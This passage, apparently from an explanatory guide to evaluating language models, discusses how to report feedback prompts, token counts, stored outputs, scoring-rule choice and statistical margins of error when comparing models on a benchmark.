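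The report should print the exact text of the feedback so readers can see whether it asked only for a restatement or also permitted a new solution. The number of extra tokens helps show whether the model restated its answer or solved the problem again. Fifteen restatements of 60 tokens each add 900 tokens. If model A instead generated 8,000 tokens for each of the 15 problems, it would add 120,000, and readers could not attribute the improvement to formatting without controls such as a fresh attempt with no feedback.

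Stored outputs let other people check all of this. They need both replies to each problem, the prompt, the token limit, and the version and settings of the scoring program. They can then run a corrected parser without paying for new responses, and see whether a second reply repeated the first answer or changed it. *ScopeBench* reread its stored responses before sending any new requests. It then resent the original prompts to the three models with the most unread answers, and every new response was also unreadable. The final scores alone would not have shown this failed attempt.

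The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing the results, because the choice can change which model scores higher. The evaluator should also report how much of a difference chance could explain. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A's six-point lead after restatement has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points if the two models' results are independent, so 100 problems are too few to establish which model is better. With 10,000 problems and the same proportions, the margin would shrink to about 1.3 points, but changing the scoring rule would still turn a six-point lead for B into a six-point lead for A.
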